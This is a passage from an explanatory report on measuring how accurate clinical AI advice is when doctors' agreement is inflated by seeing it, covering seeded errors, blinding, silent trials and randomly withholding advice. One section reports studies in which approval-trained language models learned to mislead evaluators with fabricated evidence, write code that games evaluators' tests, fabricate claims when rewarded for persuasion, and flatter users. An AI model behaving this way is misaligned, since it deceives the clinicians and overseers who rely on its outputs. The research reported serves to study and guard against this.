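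*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was broken down. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement didn't come from catching more errors.

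In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested advice that people couldn't check. They gave high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each. Four answers were wrong. Participants, about 25 per group, judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

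| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear-cut, because people who saw the model's full reasoning also accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones. The groups were small, so the fall from 53% to 47% could be chance. Still, most AI advisers supply a one-sided argument, and here that made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

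### Seeding errors

A hospital seldom has a reference standard for every case, but it can insert AI recommendations it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, to see whether reviewers catch them. The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that reviewers reject. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

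In the teaching-video study, Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI judge's scores with wrong ones without telling the 12 experts. The experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of errors off by two points on the five-point scale and 55% of those off by four. The researchers had discarded planted errors that experts would have needed outside knowledge to recognise, so the 44% applies only to errors checkable from the video.

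*Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* reports a similar figure from a larger study of AI-assisted student writing. On average, its 639 participants caught 54% of the 12 planted errors, which included fabricated citations and logical fallacies.

With a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, a hospital can estimate how often the AI is really wrong:

AI's error rate = (override rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

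Suppose doctors override 4% of recommendations, so assisted agreement is 96%. They catch 50% of seeded errors and reject 1% of right recommendations. The AI's error rate is then (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 6%, and its accuracy is about 94%. This is much better than reading the agreement score as accuracy, but it assumes that doctors catch real errors as often as seeded ones. If they catch only 20% of real errors, the AI's error rate is nearly 16%.

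Many airports test their screeners by projecting stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. At many airports, a screener who misses too many must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Among images of loose items in trays, the figure was 65%. An 88% catch rate on tests like these may therefore be a poor guide to how often screeners would catch a carefully hidden knife.

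A hospital would face the same difficulty. An engineer who plants a wrong diagnosis will tend to choose a clearly wrong one, partly so that nobody can dispute that it is wrong, but real AI errors are often plausible. One solution is to reuse errors the AI made on earlier cases, although these include only the ones someone found.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a letter T among Ls. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and here only 10% of the ordinary displays had one. The researchers mixed 250 ordinary displays with 50 test displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback after each test. This made students better at finding the T in the ordinary displays. The paper's later experiments suggest that the tests helped by making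 targets seem more common, and that the benefit was largely confined to targets resembling those in the tests.

If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a hospital deliberately adds errors to its advice in another 5%, the doctors will probably be more alert than usual, so the catch rate will overstate how well they normally check. That could be a reason to keep adding errors permanently, since the hospital would then be measuring how well doctors check under their normal working conditions. It would still need to vary the errors, or doctors may learn to catch only the kinds they have seen in tests.

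In medicine, a seeded error that gets past the reviewer could hurt someone. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regularly injecting anomalies, but only where they don't affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance. For prescription renewals, a hospital could add fictional patients to the queue, block their prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy, and tell the doctor about the test as soon as she decides. Giving false advice about a real patient is much riskier, even if the software corrects it a moment later, because the doctor may remember the false version. But reviewing fictional patients takes time that real ones need, so a busy clinic can't add many.

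### Asking for reasons

Reasons for overrides are easier to collect. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. Someone else can check a doctor's reason if she writes "potassium was high last week". If most of her reasons hold up, she is probably rejecting advice because it is wrong, and her agreement elsewhere deserves somewhat more credit. If she mostly writes "clinical judgement", the log gives little evidence either way.

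A doctor's reasons for overriding an AI can't reveal the wrong advice she accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing some agreements for rubber-stamping. A reason for agreeing is easy to fake, since the doctor can paraphrase the AI's explanation. It is more convincing if she cites a fact the AI left out, such as something the patient told her.

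### What happens when developers optimise for agreement?

If developers select or train an AI to win agreement, it can improve its agreement score by becoming more accurate or by becoming more persuasive when it is wrong.

It can be easier for a developer to raise agreement by making the AI more persuasive than by making it more accurate. The doctor who adopts right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time agrees with the AI on 87.2% of cases. If the developer makes the AI's wrong answers convincing enough that she adopts those 80% of the time too, agreement rises to 93.6%, but her accuracy falls from 86.4% to 80%. To reach 93.6% agreement through accuracy alone, the developer would have to raise the AI's accuracy from 80% to about 95%.

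This can happen without anyone intending it. A company might test several versions of its product and keep whichever one doctors accept most often. It might also train the product on their approvals. Doctronic's plan to "tune the system" where physicians found it overcautious may well correct a real fault, but it would rely on the judgments of physicians who had seen the system's advice.

Language models are especially prone to this problem because developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls positive feedback a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour and notes that models trained this way sometimes pander to users or give answers that are hard to check.

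Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the reading task, the reward came from a model that imitated human judgements, with one version based on general user preferences and another on people's evaluations of similar answers. For programming, the model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests, because pilot evaluators had tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

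Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged whether the models' outputs from before and after this training were correct. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
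|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable fabricated evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A program from before the training, also incorrect, passed 58.3% of them.

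The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models are now old, though. People with more time might also have caught more errors, but a doctor working through a queue may have less than three minutes per case.

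Larger and newer studies had similar results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 17 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. Training that made the models more persuasive about political issues also made them less accurate.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they raised a juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a stubborn juror, the models went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. The juror was a language model, so the effect may differ in size with people. The most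 effective remedy combined examples of honest persuasion, guidance on acceptable tactics and a penalty for misconduct. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications wasn't always enough.

Choosing between models by user ratings can also favour the less accurate one, even without further training. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. On a benchmark of factual questions where a simulated user repeatedly pushed back on the answers, the assistant told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9%. The model without special instructions scored 59.6%, and a strongly flattering one scored 8.7%. Yet in studies with about 400 people, who discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails, users rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

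A company that kept the best-rated assistant would therefore have dropped the most accurate one. But users didn't rate the flattering assistants significantly higher than the ordinary model, so more flattery doesn't always increase approval. The ratings also measured satisfaction rather than whether users followed the advice, and a doctor may follow a blunt adviser she dislikes.

Developers could instead ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) had a model simulate what would happen after a user acted on each answer, and showed evaluators the result before they rated the answer. This significantly reduced the misalignment caused by training on first impressions. It worked even when the simulation was imperfect, because the AI had no incentive to distort the simulation.

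## Can blinding the people who judge the AI fix the score?

If seeing the advice contaminates a doctor's judgement of it, the obvious remedy is to hide the advice until she has made her own judgement. Diagnostic researchers have long done this with scans and laboratory tests, and call it blinding or masking. Under their rule, which is also in the FDA's guidance, whoever sets the reference standard shouldn't know the result of the test under study.

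STARD, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to report whether the people setting the reference standard could see the result of the test being evaluated, according to EQUATOR Network's *13. Information available to performers or readers of the index test*. STARD does not require blinding. Seeing that result is most likely to inflate measured accuracy when the reading is subjective.

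*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes two ways the rule gets broken. In diagnostic review bias, people know the test result when they interpret the reference standard, so a positive result may make them search harder for disease. In incorporation bias, the test is part of the reference standard. The paper's example is a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same images.

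A physician who reviews an AI's prescription renewals can introduce both biases. She introduces review bias if seeing "renew" makes her read the patient's record less critically, and incorporation bias if she counts the AI's verdict among her reasons for renewing.

For a long time, this rule was based more on reasoning than on measurement. The systematic review *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (Rutjes, 2004) found limited evidence on the effects of review bias and none on incorporation bias. The labelling experiments have since provided some evidence by showing that the same model scored far higher against answer keys made with its help than against keys made without it.

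Reviewers who assess diagnostic studies often use a tool called QUADAS. In its third version, which the University of Bristol dates to February 2026, they judge the risk of bias for each accuracy estimate they select. This suits AI studies because one paper may report the AI's agreement both with people who saw its advice and with people who didn't.

"Blinded" can describe quite different arrangements:

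| What the evaluators hide | From whom | What can still distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| The advice | The person making the decision | That person's own mistakes |
| Whether the advice came from an AI or a person (source blinding) | The person making the decision, who still sees the advice | Anchoring on the advice |
| Who made each decision | Adjudicators who grade the decisions later | Clues in the wording, and errors in cases that nobody sends to them |

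A paper can truthfully call itself blinded on the strength of any one row.

### Recording an answer before the advice appears

The most direct way to hide the advice is to record the doctor's own answer before showing her the AI's, as in the endoscopy trial. She can then revise her answer.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this procedure with showing the advice from the start. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray. The other eight entered provisional diagnoses and then clicked a button to reveal the AI's answers.

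The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when the advice came first and 89% when it came second. Most findings were absent from most dogs, and the AI flagged only 11% of them, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would also have matched it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are therefore more informative than the overall match rate. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who saw it later.

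The software allowed a sharper test because it showed a red triangle beside a finding only when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should have been fairly similar except for the triangle.

| AI's confidence | Reported when advice came first | Reported when advice came second |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

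The radiologists in the right-hand column had nearly always decided before any triangle appeared, so their 15-point jump mostly reflects real differences between the findings. The jump was 28 points when the triangle was visible from the start, and the extra 13 points are a better estimate of the triangle's influence.

Radiologists who had committed to an answer seldom changed it. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, 65 towards the AI's answer and five away from it. Working backwards gives agreement with the AI on about 88.4% of findings before they saw its advice, so the advice raised agreement by only 0.6 points. Their switch rate was about 5%.

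Suppose the other group would also have matched the AI 88.4% of the time unaided. To finish at 91%, they would have needed a switch rate of about 22%, assuming no reversals. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and contained different people, and rounding in the published percentages alone would allow anything from 14% to 30%. Still, it suggests that the same advice from the same AI can have several times as much influence when doctors see it before deciding.

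Seeing the advice first also had a larger effect when the stakes were lower. Among flagged findings that needed no urgent care, radiologists reported 76% when the advice came first and 65% when it came second. Among critical findings, they reported 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs repeating, but it fits the idea that people check more carefully when a mistake could kill the patient.

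Recording a first answer didn't seem to slow people down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a modest delay. A clinic might therefore be able to get an unaided score with little added delay.

### The cost of committing first

The radiologists' reluctance to revise their answers kept their judgments independent, but it also led them to reject good advice. The AI was right on 94% of findings, judged by the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images independently. The radiologists who gave their own answer first were right on 90%. Every answer was either "present" or "absent", so one side had to be right in each disagreement, and the published figures imply that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. The radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only one disagreement in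 twenty.

Some of this resistance was useful. On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its answer from the start were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who first committed to their own. When the AI was right, those who saw its answer from the start did better, at 96% compared with 94%. The AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so radiologists who saw its advice early were slightly more accurate overall, but the study was too small to establish that seeing it early helped.

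Fogliato and colleagues cite psychological research on why people stick to a decision, including confirmation bias and the effort of reopening a finished task. That effort may have mattered a great deal in their study, where each image had 33 answers to reconsider. The endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus trial had only one, and they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements.

A hospital that tests software this way should analyze the first and final answers separately. It can use the first answers to measure the AI. The final answers show how doctors behave when they have to commit before seeing the advice. If the hospital plans to display the advice from the start, the final answers will probably understate how often its doctors will follow that advice. The radiologists who committed first also rated the AI as less useful, so the procedure could make a good product look unpopular.

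First answers may also become less independent over time. A doctor who knows that the AI is about to check her work might read less carefully, which would lower the unaided agreement even if the AI's accuracy stayed the same. After a few months, she might learn which shadows the AI tends to flag and start flagging them herself. A hospital could look for less careful reading by comparing first answers with those from doctors who don't expect advice.

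### Reading the same cases twice

Researchers can also run a crossover reader study, in which each doctor reads the same cases with and without the AI, several weeks apart. The gap, called a washout period, gives the doctor time to forget the cases. The design is efficient because it compares each doctor with herself, so differences in skill between doctors cancel out.

The order of the readings can bias the comparison. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, four radiologists read a set of mammograms without AI and then, after a six-week washout, with it. Any improvement in their own skill in the meantime would be counted as an effect of the AI. Kim and colleagues avoided this in their aneurysm study by splitting the scans into two sets. In each session, readers had the AI for one set and not for the other, so any improvement with practice helped both conditions.

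But alternating the order has a drawback when scoring the AI itself, because some unaided readings then come after the doctor has seen the AI's markings on the same scan. If she remembers a circled artery 45 days later, the average gap in the aneurysm study, her second reading isn't quite unaided. Putting all the unaided readings first prevents this, so a fixed order is better for measuring unaided agreement, though alternating is better for measuring how much the AI helps.

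Some studies leave no gap between the unaided and aided readings. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays without software and then re-read them with it in the same session. A month later, they did the same with another version of the software. The software's advice had not contaminated the unaided readings in the first session, but a second look at an X-ray can reveal things even without software, and the study did not statistically control for repeated exposure or reading order.

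According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, reviewers can check such designs with QUADAS-C, an extension of QUADAS that covers comparisons of assisted with unassisted reading. It includes questions about how researchers allocated the readings and whether readers were blind to one reading when they made the other.

### Hiding who gave the advice

Sometimes doctors need to see a suggestion because their job is to correct it. In many heart clinics, a sonographer traces the outline of the left ventricle on an ultrasound video, and a cardiologist then adjusts it. Software calculates the ejection fraction from the adjusted outline, which is the percentage of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors use that number to make decisions such as whether to implant a defibrillator.

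He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, replaced the sonographer's outline with an AI's in a random half of 3,495 ultrasound studies. Ten cardiologists adjusted the outlines without knowing whether a sonographer or the AI had drawn them. To keep the cardiologists from telling them apart, the researchers had to limit the AI to showing one traced heartbeat, as a busy sonographer would, though it could trace every one. They also matched how often the AI and the sonographers traced the heart from one angle or from two.

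The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The usual cut-off for deciding on a defibrillator is 35%, and the cardiologists' corrections moved the patient across it in only 1.3% of AI cases and 3.1% of sonographer cases.

After each study, the cardiologists guessed who had drawn the outline. They were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time, and unsure in the remaining 43%. The researchers summarised the guesses for each group with Bang's blinding index:

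blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / (all answers, including "unsure")

An index of 0 means the guesses revealed no knowledge of the source, and 1 means everyone identified it. For the sonographers' outlines, the cardiologists made 573 right guesses and 418 wrong ones in 1,755 studies, which gives 0.088. For the AI's outlines, the index was 0.075. (The paper's text swaps these two values, but the order here matches its counts.) Researchers usually regard anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding.

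The cardiologists could seldom tell whether the AI or a person had drawn an outline, so they had little opportunity to favor the AI out of trust or penalize it out of suspicion. Any general tendency to defer to a preliminary reading applied to both the AI's outlines and the human ones. This makes the comparison much fairer than an ordinary acceptance rate, where the doctor knows she is judging a machine and there is no human adviser to compare it with.

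Even with blinding, 16.8% isn't an independent measure of how often the AI was wrong, because the cardiologists saw a value in every case, and that value could anchor them whoever had produced it. Suppose a cardiologist would have measured 60% on her own, but sees 50% and settles on 54%. Her answer is four points from the value she was shown, so the trial would record no substantial change, even though her own reading would have been ten points away.

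If both kinds of outline influence cardiologists equally, the AI's lead is real but looks smaller than it is, just as the gap between two products does in an assisted agreement score. If the AI's outlines looked neater and cardiologists were more inclined to leave them unchanged, the AI could win without being more accurate. Blinding cardiologists to the source can't rule this out, because they still see how neat the outlines are.

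The average correction was 1.7 points smaller for the AI than for the sonographers when cardiologists said they were unsure of the source, but only about 0.4 points smaller when they guessed. They guessed after finishing the study, so those who had barely changed an outline may have had little to base a guess on. They could have left it nearly unchanged because it was excellent or because they hadn't examined it closely.

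### Comparing with an earlier reading

The trial contains better evidence on this point. The ultrasound studies dated from 2019, when a cardiologist reported an ejection fraction as part of each patient's care. That report came before the trial, so neither the AI's outline nor the trial sonographer's could have influenced it.

The final readings in the trial differed from the 2019 reports by an average of 6.29 percentage points when the cardiologist started from the AI's outline, and 7.23 points when she started from a sonographer's. The gap of 0.94 points had a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.34, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

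This is stronger evidence than the correction rate because persuasion alone wouldn't produce it. An AI can reduce corrections by drawing outlines that cardiologists will accept, but to bring the final reading closer to a report from 2019, it has to move them towards what a colleague found without its help. The AI couldn't have learned that colleague's habits from the hospital's records, because its developers had trained it only on videos from another centre, Stanford.

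The earlier reports also show how strong the anchoring may have been. On average, final readings differed from the value on the screen by 2.79 points in the AI group and 3.77 in the sonographer group, and from the 2019 report by about twice as much. He and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. Ordinary measurement differences probably explain some of it too, because the cardiologist in 2019 may have measured a different heartbeat or video, while the trial cardiologist started from an existing outline.

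Independent readings are also noisy. More than half of the final readings differed from the 2019 report by over five points, whether the cardiologist had started from the AI's outline or the sonographer's. The sonographer group shows that this much disagreement is normal, but a hospital that saw only the AI group's figure might conclude that the software was poor. Because the researchers assigned the studies at random, the noise should affect both groups equally.

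A gain of less than one point is modest, though, and the AI and the cardiologist produced it together. Scoring the AI alone would mean comparing its initial value with the 2019 report. That report may also be wrong, because the cardiologist who wrote it had probably started from a sonographer's measurement, as is customary, and two cardiologists can share a mistake. Heo, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, add that the trial took place at a single site and that some of its authors are inventors.

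### Blinding the adjudicators

Even if the doctors saw the AI's advice, a hospital can ask other experts to grade the decisions afterwards. These adjudicators shouldn't know which decisions came from the AI, or they may favour one side. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, adjudicators could identify the AI's recommendations by their format.

Removing the names is rarely enough to blind an adjudicator. An AI's recommendation might be three paragraphs long with every dose spelled out, while a physician writes "UTI, nitrofurantoin 5d, f/u prn". An adjudicator would soon learn to tell them apart. The amount of content can be just as revealing. Heo and colleagues describe a Japanese trial of 585 heart examinations in which cardiologists finalised the reports without being told whether the sonographer had used AI. The AI-assisted examinations contained 3.4 times as many measurements, so the cardiologists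 could easily have worked out which ones they were.

The heart trial at Cedars-Sinai suggests a way round this: reduce the AI's and the physician's recommendations to the same format. For prescriptions, that might be a fixed set of fields for the drug, dose, duration, tests and follow-up, filled in the same way for both and shown in random order. The hospital can then ask the adjudicators to guess the source of each recommendation and calculate a blinding index from their guesses.

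Standardising the advice may remove useful content, such as a warning in the AI's paragraph or a physician's good reason for departing from the guidelines. The adjudicators would then be grading something slightly different from what patients received. A standard form also cannot hide habits in the advice itself. If physicians prescribe antibiotics for coughs and the AI never does, an adjudicator may recognise the source from the treatment, and disguising the treatment would remove what she is supposed to judge.

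Choosing which cases to send to the judges is as important as disguising them. If researchers send only the cases where the AI and the human disagreed, they won't count the errors that both made. Pavlou and colleagues describe a similar problem in diagnostic studies, called partial verification bias, in which only some patients receive the reference test. If researchers give it only to patients whose first test was positive, they never find the cases that the first test missed, so they overestimate the first test's sensitivity.

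A random sample of the agreements, like the one at Cedars-Sinai Connect, is enough to correct this. Suppose doctors agreed with an AI on 900 of 1,000 cases. Adjudicators examine all 100 disagreements and find the AI was right in 40. They also examine a random 150 of the agreements and find the AI was right in 144. Each sampled agreement stands for six, so the AI was right in an estimated 864 of the 900. Its accuracy is (864 + 40) / 1,000, or 90.4%. If the hospital had assumed that every agreement was correct, it would have reported 94%.

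The estimate is imprecise because it depends on six errors in a sample of 150. The true error rate among the agreements could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%, which would put the AI's accuracy between roughly 87% and 92%. A larger sample would narrow this range. The method works even if the original doctors copied every answer, provided the adjudicators are independent and usually right.

Mixing in cases where the AI and the physician agreed also helps prevent bias in the adjudicators' judgments. If they know that every case is a dispute, they know that somebody probably made a mistake, and they may look harder for one. They shouldn't see the two recommendations side by side either, because identical ones would reveal an agreement. The safest procedure is for them to decide each case themselves before seeing any recommendation, and then grade the AI's and the physician's. This also keeps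 them from assuming that one of the two must be right.

Papers often state that experts reviewed cases "independently", but this may mean only that they didn't consult one another. They may still have seen the AI's output. If the AI took the patient's history, as in Utah's pilot, even an adjudicator who never sees its recommendation depends on the questions it asked. To check for this, a clinician would have to call the patients in some of the sampled cases and take their histories again.

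## What can be learned by withholding the advice?

Asking doctors to record an answer before they see the AI's advice adds a step to every case, and the doctors know that the software is about to check their work. A hospital can avoid both problems by hiding the advice altogether, either on every case before launch or on a few randomly chosen cases afterwards. The software still saves its recommendation, so the hospital can later compare it with a decision that the advice couldn't have influenced.

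### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases, but the people making decisions don't see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in context* that this design is also called "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". Any agreement rate from the trial compares the AI's output with decisions people made without its help, and it comes from the hospital's own patients, equipment and staff.

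In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe such a trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Their AI used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage, to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

They scored the AI by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the AI gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. An AUC of 1 means the AI always ranks the obstructed kidney higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

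The AI's AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection. The researchers then ran the AI on new patients for five months in 2020 while the clinical team treated them as usual, and the AUC fell to 0.50. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen, the AI flagged all 523 kidney scans as obstructed, when only 136 were.

The new patients were younger, and the balance of left and right kidneys had changed, but giving the AI each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main fault was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85.

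The team then retrained the AI on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans, where the AUC was 0.91. This is better evidence than the 0.85, because the team chose the repair that produced the 0.85 by trying several on the same scans it used to calculate that score.

If the hospital had skipped the silent trial, doctors would have seen a warning of obstruction for every infant. Those who deferred to the warnings might have ordered painful tests, and their agreement would have made warnings caused by a file-format bug look accurate.

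Even the repaired AI would have had a poor agreement rate. Its published sensitivity and specificity imply that it matched the surgical decision on only about 59% of scans in the second trial, despite its AUC of 0.91. Much of the disagreement resulted from the low cut-off, which the researchers chose because missing an obstruction is worse than raising a false alarm.

A silent trial doesn't establish whether the human decision was right. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery for it, and they acknowledge that this depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. The AI couldn't influence the surgeons, but if it disagreed with a surgeon's mistaken decision, the trial still counted the AI as wrong.

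Short trials may also end before the truth is known. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI silently on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester over two months. They couldn't follow the patients long enough to learn who had cancer, so they assumed 1% did.

To estimate sensitivity, they used a separate set of 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer, and the AI flagged 95.9% of them. They included an X-ray only if the radiologist's original report mentioned an abnormality that needed follow-up. That suited their purpose, which was to decide which X-rays radiologists should read first, but it means the 95.9% leaves out every cancer the radiologists had missed, including any the AI would have found.

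*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial in healthcare. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that terminology and reporting vary. An international project called CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until that guidance is available, a buyer should at least ask who could see the output, which version of the software ran, and where the right answers came from.

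More importantly, a silent trial can't show how people will act on the advice. A hospital that measures 70% unaided agreement before launch doesn't know whether the figure will be 72% or 95% once doctors can see the advice. The 70% figure will also go out of date as the software, patients and doctors change.

### Hiding the advice on a random share

Random withholding measures both rates at the same time, after launch. The software computes advice for every case, but hides it on a randomly chosen share. The exposure effect is then a subtraction:

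exposure effect = agreement rate where advice is shown − agreement rate where it is hidden

Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 cases and hides the AI's advice on 500 of them, chosen at random. Doctors match the AI on 350 of those 500, or 70%, and on 8,360 of the other 9,500, or 88%. The exposure effect is the difference, 18 points. Random selection should make the two groups equally difficult on average, so this difference is a fair estimate of how much showing the advice raised agreement.

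The 95% margin of error on the 70% is about 4 points, if the cases are independent:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.04

The margin on the 18-point difference is almost the same, because the 9,500 other cases add very little uncertainty. The hospital can therefore say that showing the advice raises agreement by between 14 and 22 points. It would have to hide the advice on 2,000 cases to halve the margin.

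These two rates also imply that doctors adopted the advice in at least 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. This switch rate was exactly 60% if they never reversed away from the advice, and higher if they sometimes did.

Hiding the advice continuously also helps explain changes over time. Radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study came to reject far fewer of the AI's alerts. If the alerts had become more accurate, agreement should also have risen on a random sample of hidden ones. If agreement had risen only where the alerts were visible, the radiologists must have been responding to them differently, though this wouldn't show whether the cause was learning or deference.

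The doctor has to know when the advice is turned off. Many products display something only when they find a problem, so an empty screen normally means "nothing found". A doctor who doesn't know that the software is hiding its output may take the empty screen as reassurance, and the software will still have influenced her decision. A plain notice solves this, although it may also prompt her to read more carefully than usual.

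### Randomising by case, clinician or site

Randomising by case is the most efficient choice because each doctor works both with and without the advice, so differences between doctors largely cancel out. But doctors can carry what they learn from the visible advice into the cases where it is hidden.

Randomising by clinician avoids this, since some doctors never see the advice. But decisions by the same doctor resemble one another, so 500 cases from a few doctors carry less information than 500 from many. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

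design effect = 1 + (cases per doctor − 1) × correlation between cases from the same doctor

Suppose the correlation is 0.05. If five doctors handle 100 hidden cases each, the design effect is about 6, so the 500 cases give as much information as about 84 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4 points to 10. If 50 doctors handle ten each, the margin is about 5 points.

Randomising by site makes sense when colleagues share screens or discuss every case. It needs many hospitals, though, because hospitals differ in their patients and habits as well as their doctors. With only two hospitals, any difference between them could have existed before the software arrived.

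### A risk score for judges

Some of the best evidence from randomly withholding advice comes from courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate whether the person will miss court or be arrested again, and a local formula turns the estimates into a recommendation. The score is much simpler than a modern AI, but the same experiment would work with an AI.

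Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from an experiment in which chance determined whether the judge received the assessment. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a similar experiment with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The published figures give these agreement rates:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
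|---|---|---|
| **Wisconsin, all cases** | 70% | 76% |
| Release recommended | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail recommended | 43% | 52% |
| **Utah, all cases** | 42% | 48% |
| Release recommended | 20% | 28% |
| Release not recommended | 85% | 84% |

The exposure effect was about 6 points in both places, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 10 points in Wisconsin. The advice influenced judges much less than GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labelling of quotes, perhaps because the judges had experience making the decision and had a file or a hearing to rely on.

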